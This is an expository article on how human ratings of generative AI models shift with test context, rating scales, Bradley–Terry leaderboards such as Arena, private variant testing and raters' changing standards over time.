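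Stronger counter-evidence comes from the original test of 187 systems. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, gathered clips from nine past contests and from a software toolkit called ESPnet. Each listener rated one clip from every system. The researchers then compared the new averages with the original results of each contest. Some of the results were:

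| Source of the voices | Correlation of old and new scores | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard Challenge 2008 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Blizzard Challenge 2010 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Blizzard Challenge 2011 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| ESPnet | 0.99 | 0.09 |

(Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. The typical difference is the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight.)

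The correlations are very high, considering that the listeners, their native language and the accompanying voices had all changed. But as with two editions of a prompt set, scores can correlate highly and still shift a lot in absolute terms. The 2018 voice conversion systems kept nearly the same scores relative to each other, but their absolute scores changed noticeably.

The order is much less stable among systems of similar quality. For the top 11 systems, the rank correlation with the original test was 0.83 in the test of 93 systems but only 0.31 in the test of 11. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, so the only changes were between systems that the original test had not clearly separated.

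### Context effects in recent audio tests

The same problem appears in newer tests of other kinds of audio. Lechler and Balić asked listeners to rate speech compressed by four codecs against a clean recording and an "anchor", a deliberately poor version. When they replaced the anchor with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, although the codecs had not changed.

Lechler and Balić also found that two codecs, Stablecodec and ESC, changed order with the anchor. With the poorer anchor, Stablecodec scored below ESC when listeners rated one codec at a time, and a repeat of the test confirmed this. With the better anchor, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC. Lechler and Balić suspected that the particular distortions in the poorer anchor caused the reversal, but they could not fully explain it.

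Knowing an item's role can also affect how listeners score it. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), 42 people rated recordings that included versions muffled by removing the high frequencies. One group of listeners gave these versions much lower scores when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The researchers attribute this to the group's training, which had explicitly mentioned anchors and so led the listeners to expect something bad.

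*SAM Audio* (2025), about a model that isolates one sound from a recording, warns that a better reference can lower the scores of otherwise good outputs. Partly for this reason, the paper uses a test in which listeners give absolute ratings to outputs presented side by side.

In *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), listeners rated 400 speech clips in separate tests for each sampling rate, which limits how much high-frequency detail a recording can contain, and then rated the same clips mixed together. Competing programs learned from the separate tests and had to predict scores in the mixed ones. They made the largest errors on clips with the lowest sampling rate, perhaps because these sound dull beside more detailed ones. This evidence is indirect, however, because the programs' errors do not show how much the listeners' scores changed between the separate and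 mixed tests.

### The question and the steps of the scale

A score can also change when the clips stay the same but the rating form changes. In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions to listeners. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. When they ran listening tests with identical clips, both the instructions and the size of the scale's steps affected the scores of some systems.

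The size of the steps on a rating scale could affect the score. Suppose ten listeners all feel that a clip deserves 4.3. Each would choose 4 on a scale with whole steps and 4.5 on a scale with half steps, so the MOS would differ by half a point even though their opinions are identical. If their opinions varied more, much of the rounding would cancel out.

The instructions can also give listeners information about the clips. Cooper and Yamagishi's 2023 instructions described every voice as computer-generated, but five of the top 11 "systems" were recordings of people. Readers in the poetry experiment rated poems lower when they believed an AI had written them, so these instructions may have lowered the scores of the human recordings.

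The length of a clip can also affect its score. Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier work in which the same sentence received different scores when it was heard alone, in a paragraph and in a dialogue, and the scores did not always correlate. A team that switches from single sentences to whole paragraphs may therefore be measuring a different quality, as well as getting scores in a different part of the scale.

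### Which comparisons survive

A simple model helps to separate the safe comparisons from the unsafe ones. Suppose that in any one test

score = *a* + *b* × quality,

where *a* and *b* depend on the selection of items, the question and the scale, and *b* is always positive. In this made-up example, the earlier test covers a wide range of quality (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.04), and the later one covers a narrower range (*a* = −1, *b* = 0.06):

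| System | Quality | Score in earlier test | Score in later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system A | 60 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Old system B | 80 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| New system | 85 | not included | 4.1 |

B beats A in both tests, but the gap between them grows from 0.8 to 1.2 points. A reported lead of 1.2 points for a new voice is therefore a poor guide to how large the improvement would seem in another test.

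Absolute scores are the hardest results to compare between tests that include different items. Comparing the new system's 4.1 with B's published 4.2 would suggest that the new system was slightly worse, but when listeners heard both in the later test, it scored 0.3 points higher than B. Testing rival systems together, as Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues advise, avoids this mistake.

Real ratings do not follow a straight line exactly, and systems with nearly equal scores can swap places, as Stablecodec and ESC did. Even in a shared test, a difference between systems may not come from the technology. In the 2021 re-test, the best Blizzard system from 2013 averaged 4.01, significantly higher than the 3.63 for the best system from 2016. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this mainly to the recordings from which the teams had built the voices. To isolate technical progress, a tester would need to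 build the old and new systems from the same speaker's recordings and play both to the same listeners.

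## Pairwise comparison and the ratings computed from votes

The other voices in a listening test can move a voice's score by a whole point, but they seldom change which of two clearly different voices scores higher. A tester who mainly wants a ranking can therefore use pairwise comparisons. Turning thousands of the resulting wins and losses into one rating per generative model requires a statistical model.

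### Why choosing is easier than scoring

A rater who chooses between two pictures doesn't have to remember what a score of 4 means. A strict rater is strict with both pictures, so the strictness cancels out. This fits what Chen and colleagues found on Arena in 2024, where the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend even as "both are bad" votes became more common.

People can also choose between two images quickly. In *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a session of up to three choices about preference or plausibility took 12.5 seconds on average. The researchers compared four image models for Rapidata, a company that sells human ratings. They used pairwise comparisons because they considered them more intuitive than rating single images. Each model generated four images for each of 282 prompts, and each image was compared with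 all twelve images from the other models for the same prompt. For each pair, the researchers collected 26 votes on each of three questions, which came to more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people using mobile apps.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Four models form only six pairs, but 100 models form 4,950. Voters will rarely or never compare most of these pairs, so the ratings have to estimate those results mostly from votes on other pairs.

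### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength *p*, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of the time. Arena and many other sites convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where the same formula becomes

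P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R is a model's rating. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten:

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

With two models, the rating difference can also be calculated from the votes. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. With many models, a program searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable.

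Arena's first version used Elo's own procedure, which changes the ratings after every vote:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If *K* is 4, a model that beats an equally rated rival gains 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 points. The latest votes count most, which suits a chess player who improves but not a model that stays the same. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

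The table makes advertised gains easier to judge. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announces a gain of 79 points over the company's previous image model. This corresponds to a win rate of 61%, so people would still prefer the old model's picture about four times in ten. Gaps at the top are often much smaller. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which copied Arena's image ranking in February 2026, lists the first three models at 1248, 1237 and 1233, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The first model's 11-point lead over the second corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%.

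### What a rating leaves out

The ratings have no natural zero. The formula uses only the differences between them, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions, and someone has to set the level by convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which Arena shifted all its ratings so that one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a rating of exactly 1,114. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen instead made their four models' strengths add up to 100. Under that convention, adding a fifth model would lower the average from 25 to 20 even if the first four produced the same images as before.

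The gap between two ratings measures how consistently people prefer one generator's output to the other's, which is different from how much better they think it is. Suppose two generators draw almost identical pictures, but one leaves a small smudge in the corner. If 95% of voters notice the smudge and choose the clean picture, the gap is 512 points. Two generators with completely different styles may split the audience evenly and get the same rating.

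A rating also cannot show that an answer is good enough. Five bad models compared only with each other would get the same ratings as five excellent ones if the win rates within each group were the same. Arena's "both are bad" button collects some of the missing information, but the formula that Huang and colleagues give allows only a win, a loss or a tie, which counts as half a win for each side.

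A higher rating for this year's best model can therefore mean that people prefer it to last year's best, but it doesn't show whether either model is good enough for the job they have in mind.

### Comparing models that never met

Bradley–Terry ratings can compare two models that were never paired in a vote by using their results against shared opponents. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. A should then be 200 points above C and win 76% of votes between them.

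A public site depends heavily on such chains because it keeps retiring old models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 243 public models on Arena and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they acknowledge this.

Votes can determine the rating gap between an old group of models and a new one only if each group has won at least one comparison against the other. If no voter ever compares an old model with a new one, someone could add 300 points to every new model and the ratings would fit the votes just as well. If the new models win every comparison between the groups, a larger gap always fits the votes better, so no finite gap fits best.

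Even with a connected chain of comparisons, ratings can be misleading if the prompts change. Suppose models B and C were equally good at the chat prompts of 2024, when C was withdrawn. By 2026 most prompts are coding tasks, and A beats B by 200 points. The ratings then put A 200 points above C as well. But if C would have beaten B by 100 points on code, A's real lead over C on current prompts would be only 100 points.

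Singh and colleagues simulated how removing a model affects rankings when the mix of tasks changes. They used four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second task became common, the ranking of all four models differed from the ranking when every model was kept. The size of the effect on Arena is harder to judge because the researchers chose these win rates to differ sharply, but Arena's prompts did shift. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024.

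In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and says that reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often the site shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a model that appeared too often or too rarely, but it can't supply votes on prompts that a retired model never answered. Linking two editions of a prompt set is difficult for the same reason when the old models are gone.

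### How easy prompts compress ratings

A rating gap depends on the prompts as well as on the two models. Suppose that 70% of visitors' prompts are so easy that nobody can see a difference between the answers, and voters choose at random. On the other 30%, the better model wins 80% of the votes. Its overall win rate is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%

That is a lead of about 63 points, whereas the harder prompts alone would give a lead of 241. The result is the same if voters press "tie" instead of guessing, because a tie counts as half a win for each model.

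| Prompts with no visible difference | Better model's overall win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 241 |
| 30% | 71% | 156 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 |
| 70% | 59% | 63 |
| 90% | 53% | 21 |

This compression can hide progress. As models improve, they all handle more of the everyday prompts well, so a new model may be far better at difficult requests and still lead by only 20 points. The lead can also grow without either model changing. If visitors start asking harder questions and the share of easy prompts falls from 70% to 50%, the lead grows from 63 to 108 points.

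Arena tries to limit the problem by ranking models separately on difficult prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the "hard" category includes about a third of all text prompts. The Expert ranking, which opened in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% with the deepest and most specific requests. Arena reports that the Expert prompts separate models more sharply. A 100-point gap in the Expert ranking is not equivalent to a 100-point gap in the overall ranking.

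Arena also changed the mix of votes in May 2026, when it began to count votes from conversations that visitors had started with a single model. Arena turns 10% of these conversations into a battle between two models. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and Arena doesn't count a battle if the visitor skips the choice. If visitors skip mainly when they see no difference, win rates from these votes are less compressed toward 50% than those from ordinary votes. In the example above, the better model would win 80% of these votes instead of 59%.

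### Separability and votes that resemble coin tosses

Two models can be hard to tell apart even on a difficult prompt, because each gives a different answer every time. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measured this with a quantity they call separability. For one prompt, they took five outputs from each model and used a program to calculate how similar the texts were:

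separability = the higher of the two models' self-similarities − similarity between the models

Self-similarity is how much one model's outputs resemble each other. All the similarities lie between 0 and 1, as in these made-up examples:

| Prompt | Self-similarity of A | Self-similarity of B | Similarity between A and B | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a short news item | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
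| Summarise a rambling conversation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Write any story you like | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The news summaries all resemble each other, and the stories vary so much that neither model has a recognisable style. In both cases, a vote on one pair of outputs gives little information about the next pair.

Ghosh and colleagues then asked 30 people to judge summaries by language models such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B. For each article or conversation, a rater compared five pairs of summaries, each newly generated by the same two models. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. When separability was 0.2 or less, most sets of five votes were split between the two models. Votes became more consistent as separability rose.

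Coin tosses would be far less consistent than that, since five tosses all match only about 6% of the time. So the raters did have preferences, but the winner often depended on which summaries they happened to see. Better raters would not solve this. Even a voter who judges quality perfectly would pick the better model only 54% of the time if that model were better by 0.1 points on average and each model's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

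Confirming a small lead therefore takes many votes. Arena would need about 3,800 direct votes between the two models, or the equivalent in indirect evidence, to distinguish the image leader's 51.6% from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to votes on prompts that separate the models. In their version of Elo, a vote at a separability of 0.7 moves the rating almost four times as far as one at 0.2. It narrowed the gaps between models when they tried it, but they used only 600 sets of ratings and call the result a pilot. The weighting also changes what the rating means. The unweighted win rate better describes the experience of a visitor who mostly asks easy questions and only occasionally notices a difference between models.

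### Private testing and selected scores

The best-known criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that Arena let companies enter several unnamed variants before a release, see their scores privately and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. Singh and colleagues collected battles and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

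Choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but the paper gives two different figures, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for twenty.

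Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that the two copies of Aya-Vision had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ.

Arena's estimate is plausible for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by about 14 points on average. New votes would correct that error. But variants also differ in ways that voters consistently notice. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten is about 31 points above the average variant, and new votes won't remove that lead.

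Arena regards such a lead as a real improvement, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues suspect that it often reflects the habits of Arena's visitors. They trained a small language model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against another model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set with a software judge, so the experiment shows nothing about human votes. The 112% relative gain that the paper reports was indeed measured only on ArenaHard, but the visitors' prompts do repeat. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

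The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Arena differed from the one it released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When Singh's paper appeared a few weeks later, Arena first answered that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because the paper's objection was that companies could hide their other scores.

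The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes. The paper estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, and that fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because Arena also counted models such as Llama as open, although only their weights are public and not their training data. The paper lists these models separately at 29.7%, so its combined share for both groups is 38.6%.

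Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena had originally promised to do this only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel. But it still lets companies test multiple variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three, and to publish every score.

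### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and calculated the ratings again. Some of the results were:

| Data | Votes or games | Deleted to change first place | Share |
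|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena data date from when two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. In the two decisive votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets carry extra weight because they differ more from what the ratings predict. If the predicted chance of winning is 95%, a loss differs from the prediction by 0.95, while a loss to an equally rated model differs by only 0.5.

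Huang and colleagues changed the leader by deleting two votes, but they chose those votes for their effect. Deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. The result does show that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so ranking first meant very little. The basketball rankings were fragile too, although the results of games don't depend on taste. MT-bench was the most stable of the human-rated tests, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. But it compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top models would also make a ranking stable.

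### Length, formatting and style control

Voters may also reward an answer's appearance. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has an interest in the matter, argues that length, bold text and emojis win votes on Arena even for wrong answers. Its staff looked at 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about as often as two people choosing at random would disagree. This would be less striking if many of the votes were between nearly equal answers, or if Surge's staff checked facts while the voters had asked for something entertaining.

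Arena's answer is style control, which adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − *s*)/400))

Here *s* is the advantage, in points, that A gets from its style in that comparison. The program estimates the ratings and the value of each style feature together. It can separate them because a model's answer is longer than its rival's in some battles and shorter in others. Suppose that A beats B in 64% of votes when A's answer is longer, a lead of 100 points, and in 47% when it is shorter, a deficit of 20. These figures fit a 40-point advantage for A and a 60-point advantage for the longer answer. LMArena has published the code for this calculation, so outsiders can repeat it on the votes the site releases.

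The correction for style is imperfect because it deducts the same amount for extra length whether that length is padding or a step that the shorter answer left out. In August 2025 Arena switched its web search leaderboard back to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Other influences have needed separate corrections. In battles that begin in the middle of a conversation, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

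Adjusting ratings for style cannot correct for false statements written in plain prose. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that also accounts for the accuracy of answers. A company can now quote a rating with or without each adjustment, so a fair comparison of two models over time has to use the same version of the rating for both.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A single list of ratings assumes that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they will also prefer A to C. A group of people can break this rule even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three equally large groups of voters rank three image models as follows:

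| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who like bold colours | A | B | C |
| Voters who like fine detail | B | C | A |
| Voters who like quiet pictures | C | A | B |

If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of votes, and all pairs are compared equally often, the three models get the same rating. The rating formula then wrongly predicts an even split in every pair.

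The ratings then depend on how often each pair is compared. If A and B are compared nine times as often as either of the other pairs, the unweighted formula puts A about 100 points above B, with C halfway between them. It predicts that A will beat C 57% of the time, although A loses two-thirds of those votes. Weighting the pairs equally would make the three ratings equal again, but only a table of results for each pair can show that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

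Publishing separate ratings for different kinds of prompts also helps, since circles are less likely when voters want similar things.

### Arena's picture, video and design boards in late 2026

Arena is now far larger than the site its critics studied. In June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. It has separate boards for generating and editing images, generating videos from text or an image, and editing videos. On the web-design board, visitors use pages and programs built by two models, and Arena wants them to consider how well the result works, how natural it feels and how closely it follows the intended design. A board for 3D scenes opened on November 24.

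The rules for these boards changed several times during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Possible effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| January | Arena removes duplicate votes from the picture and video boards | Repeated votes lose their extra weight |
| February | Arena filters vague prompts out of the text-to-image board | Gaps between models may widen |
| February | The web-design board separates single pages from larger applications | A model can rank differently in each category |
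| March | Only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on a video | Voters know what they wanted, and onlookers no longer count |
| October | Picture votes from Agent Mode, where models carry out longer tasks, count too | The mix of prompts may change |

Most of these changes are sensible. Someone who asked for a video of a dog on a beach can probably judge whether it matches the request better than a stranger can. But earlier ratings included strangers' preferences, so a video model's rating could change in March even if its videos stayed the same.

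Subtracting January's ratings from December's doesn't measure a year's progress. It is safer to find an old and a new model on the same day's leaderboard and convert the difference in their ratings into an expected win rate. The best evidence is a large number of recent votes that compare the two models directly.

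## How raters' standards change over time

Only absolute ratings show whether people find a model's answers good enough, but these ratings can fall even if nobody changes the model. Suppose users accepted 85% of a chatbot's answers last year and accept only 75% this year. There are four main explanations:

- the company changed the model or the way it runs it
- users now ask harder questions
- different people, with stricter tastes, now do the rating
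- the same people now expect more or look more closely.

The last explanation is rater drift, a change over time in the standard that raters apply to the same output. To isolate it, researchers need many ratings of something that stayed the same, from people who don't know which product they are judging.

### Unchanged models on Arena

Arena's early voting records come close to this. For the period between May 2023 and August 2024, Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million blind votes in which both models had fixed versions. Some were dated versions that companies describe as unchanging, and others had fixed weights that anyone can download. The researchers excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different versions at different times, which left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

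Arena kept adding better models, so the researchers compared each pair only with itself. In simplified form, they fitted

chance of "both are bad" = starting level of the pair + monthly change × months since May 2023

The starting level accounts for how good the two models are. The monthly change was +1.71 percentage points (standard error 0.18), and "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average.

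| Outcome | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties hardly changed. The stronger model's share of the wins changed by no more than 1.9 points in either direction, based on the 95% interval.

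Comparisons were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and had only partly recovered by December. Only 8% of the votes date from that year, and the early ones covered few models. The evidence that comparisons hold steady is therefore good for 2024 but weak for 2023.

The fourteen model pairs that visitors judged often in both years support the main result without the need for a regression. The share of "both are bad" votes on these pairs rose by 7.8 percentage points overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 points a month. The pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, as well as small open models.

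The models on the site improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024. A model drawn from the votes in the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the first. But the share of all votes that were "both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so it did not reflect this progress.

### Checks on the prompts, the models and the website

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in ways that should have removed the rise if something other than the voters had caused it:

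| Possible cause | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Allow for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 points |
| Different prompts | Use only easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Changes to the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes to the models | Use only models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
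| Changes to the website | Look only within periods between major page changes | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Look only within periods between any page changes | 1.03 |
| A rush of visitors in August 2024 | Leave out the last week | 1.56 |

The estimated rise was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in all but one. The exception used only prompts that recurred often, which is the closest the records come to keeping the prompts the same. Its estimate was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the rise could be due to chance.

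The check on answer length is meant to catch changes in how a company runs a model. Even if the model itself stays the same, a new hidden instruction or a tighter length limit would probably change how much it writes. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer lengths. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month, while those from Llama 3 70B became about 6% longer. Changes in the prompts could have caused some of these shifts. But the slower rise among the eight stable models suggests that changes in how companies ran the others may explain part of the overall rise.

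Changes to the website are a less likely cause. Its programmers changed the voting page 56 times, and eleven of those changes were major. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 percentage points around the major changes, and by the same amount around 36 comparison dates with no major change nearby.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Stricter voters replacing lenient ones can't fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because individual voters also chose that option more often over time. Among 24,508 voters who took part over at least a month, the rate rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. Among voters who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a larger standard error of 0.68.

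Newcomers also became stricter. On the same pair, a person's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. Many newcomers had probably used better chatbots elsewhere by then, although people who discovered Arena later may also have differed in other ways.

Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times on the site were also 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people with less experience.

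### A rise shared by nearly all the models

Of the eighteen models with enough votes to check, seventeen had a significant rise, and the average was 1.40 points a month. If the cause had been one company quietly weakening its model, the rise would have been concentrated in that model's pairs.

For each of these models, Chen and colleagues then estimated how much the share had risen each month in pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that rise from the model's own results. In this made-up example, the correction reduces model X's rise from 1.5 points a month to 0.2:

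| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" in X's pairs | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Rise since January in pairs without X | 0 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| X after the correction | 15.0% | 15.2% | 15.4% |

In the real data, the correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

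This is strong evidence that the companies had not each weakened their models separately. It does not show whether visitors' questions had become harder, because questions that were harder for every model would have raised the share in all the pairs, and the subtraction would have removed that rise too. The evidence against harder questions comes from the separate checks of language, topic and difficulty.

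### Limits of the Arena evidence

The records identify voters by network address. People in an office may share an address, and one person may use several. If a lenient student leaves a shared house and a strict one moves in, it looks as if one voter has become stricter. A regular voter whose address changes counts as a new voter. The standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty in the results for "the same voter".

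The published records also contain no prompts or answers. An AI model assigned the difficulty labels, which are so crude that two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. Visitors may have learned which questions chatbots fail and asked them more often. The researchers calculated that, on their assumptions, such hidden differences would account for the whole rise only if a complete description of the prompts explained about 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded features explained only 2%, possibly because they describe the prompts poorly.

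Few pairs of models cover the whole period. Half of the votes came from pairs that visitors judged for about two months or less, so the fifteen-month trend mostly combines shorter, overlapping trends. Among pairs with at least six months of votes, which were mostly older open models, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

The votes also can't show whether people raised their standards or got better at noticing errors. Suppose a voter once thought the better of two answers deserved a 6, and accepted anything above 5. Shown the same answers now, the voter will press "both are bad" if their threshold has risen to 7, or if they have learned to spot invented quotations and think the better answer deserves a 4. Chen and colleagues call both changes becoming "pickier", but learning to spot more errors also makes the voter a better judge.

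The records end in August 2024, and nobody can simply extend the trend to 2026. At 1.71 points a month, or about 20.5 points a year, a pair that started at 17% would reach 100% in about four years. The rise must slow at some point, but these votes don't show when.

### Adaptation-level theory

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, the work of the psychologist Harry Helson. According to Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, Helson developed it from the 1930s onwards, originally to explain colour vision, and psychologists and economists later took it up. In its simplest form, people compare a thing with the average of similar things they have experienced:

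judgement = *k* × (quality − average quality experienced)

Here *k* is a positive constant. Someone who has used chatbots of quality 40, 50 and 60 has an average of 50, so an answer of quality 60 seems good. After they use two more, of quality 70 and 80, their average rises to 60 and the same answer seems ordinary.

The other items in a listening test stretch the rating scale within a single session, whereas an adaptation level builds up over months and across products. This could explain why newcomers were strict from their first vote, and why voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote. The second result was easy to check because Arena chose the models in each battle. If a person's average rests on 100 earlier answers, one more answer that is 30 points better than average raises it by only about 0.3 points.

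But nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others use weaker AI before they all rate the same saved answers.

Bad answers may also have seemed worse because they had become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people fewer and fewer blue dots and found that they began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. Arena's voters could similarly have begun to call mediocre answers bad. But rarity often has the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*,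 about finding cancerous cells in blood samples, notes that people usually become more reluctant to report a rare target. The direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgment if it was right, which Arena's voters don't, since they learn only the models' names.

### Test–retest reliability and the intraclass correlation

Arena's votes can show a shift in the average, but they show little about how consistently one person judges one output. Researchers measure this consistency, called test–retest reliability, by having the same people rate the same thing again later.

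The same person can score the same answer very differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and they attributed 25 of these to content that gave people no basis for a stable opinion, such as a greeting. They had selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

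Pairwise choices can also be unstable when the difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of answers after three days. Their choices were much less consistent when they had called one answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The researchers used only the "much better" choices in later tests.

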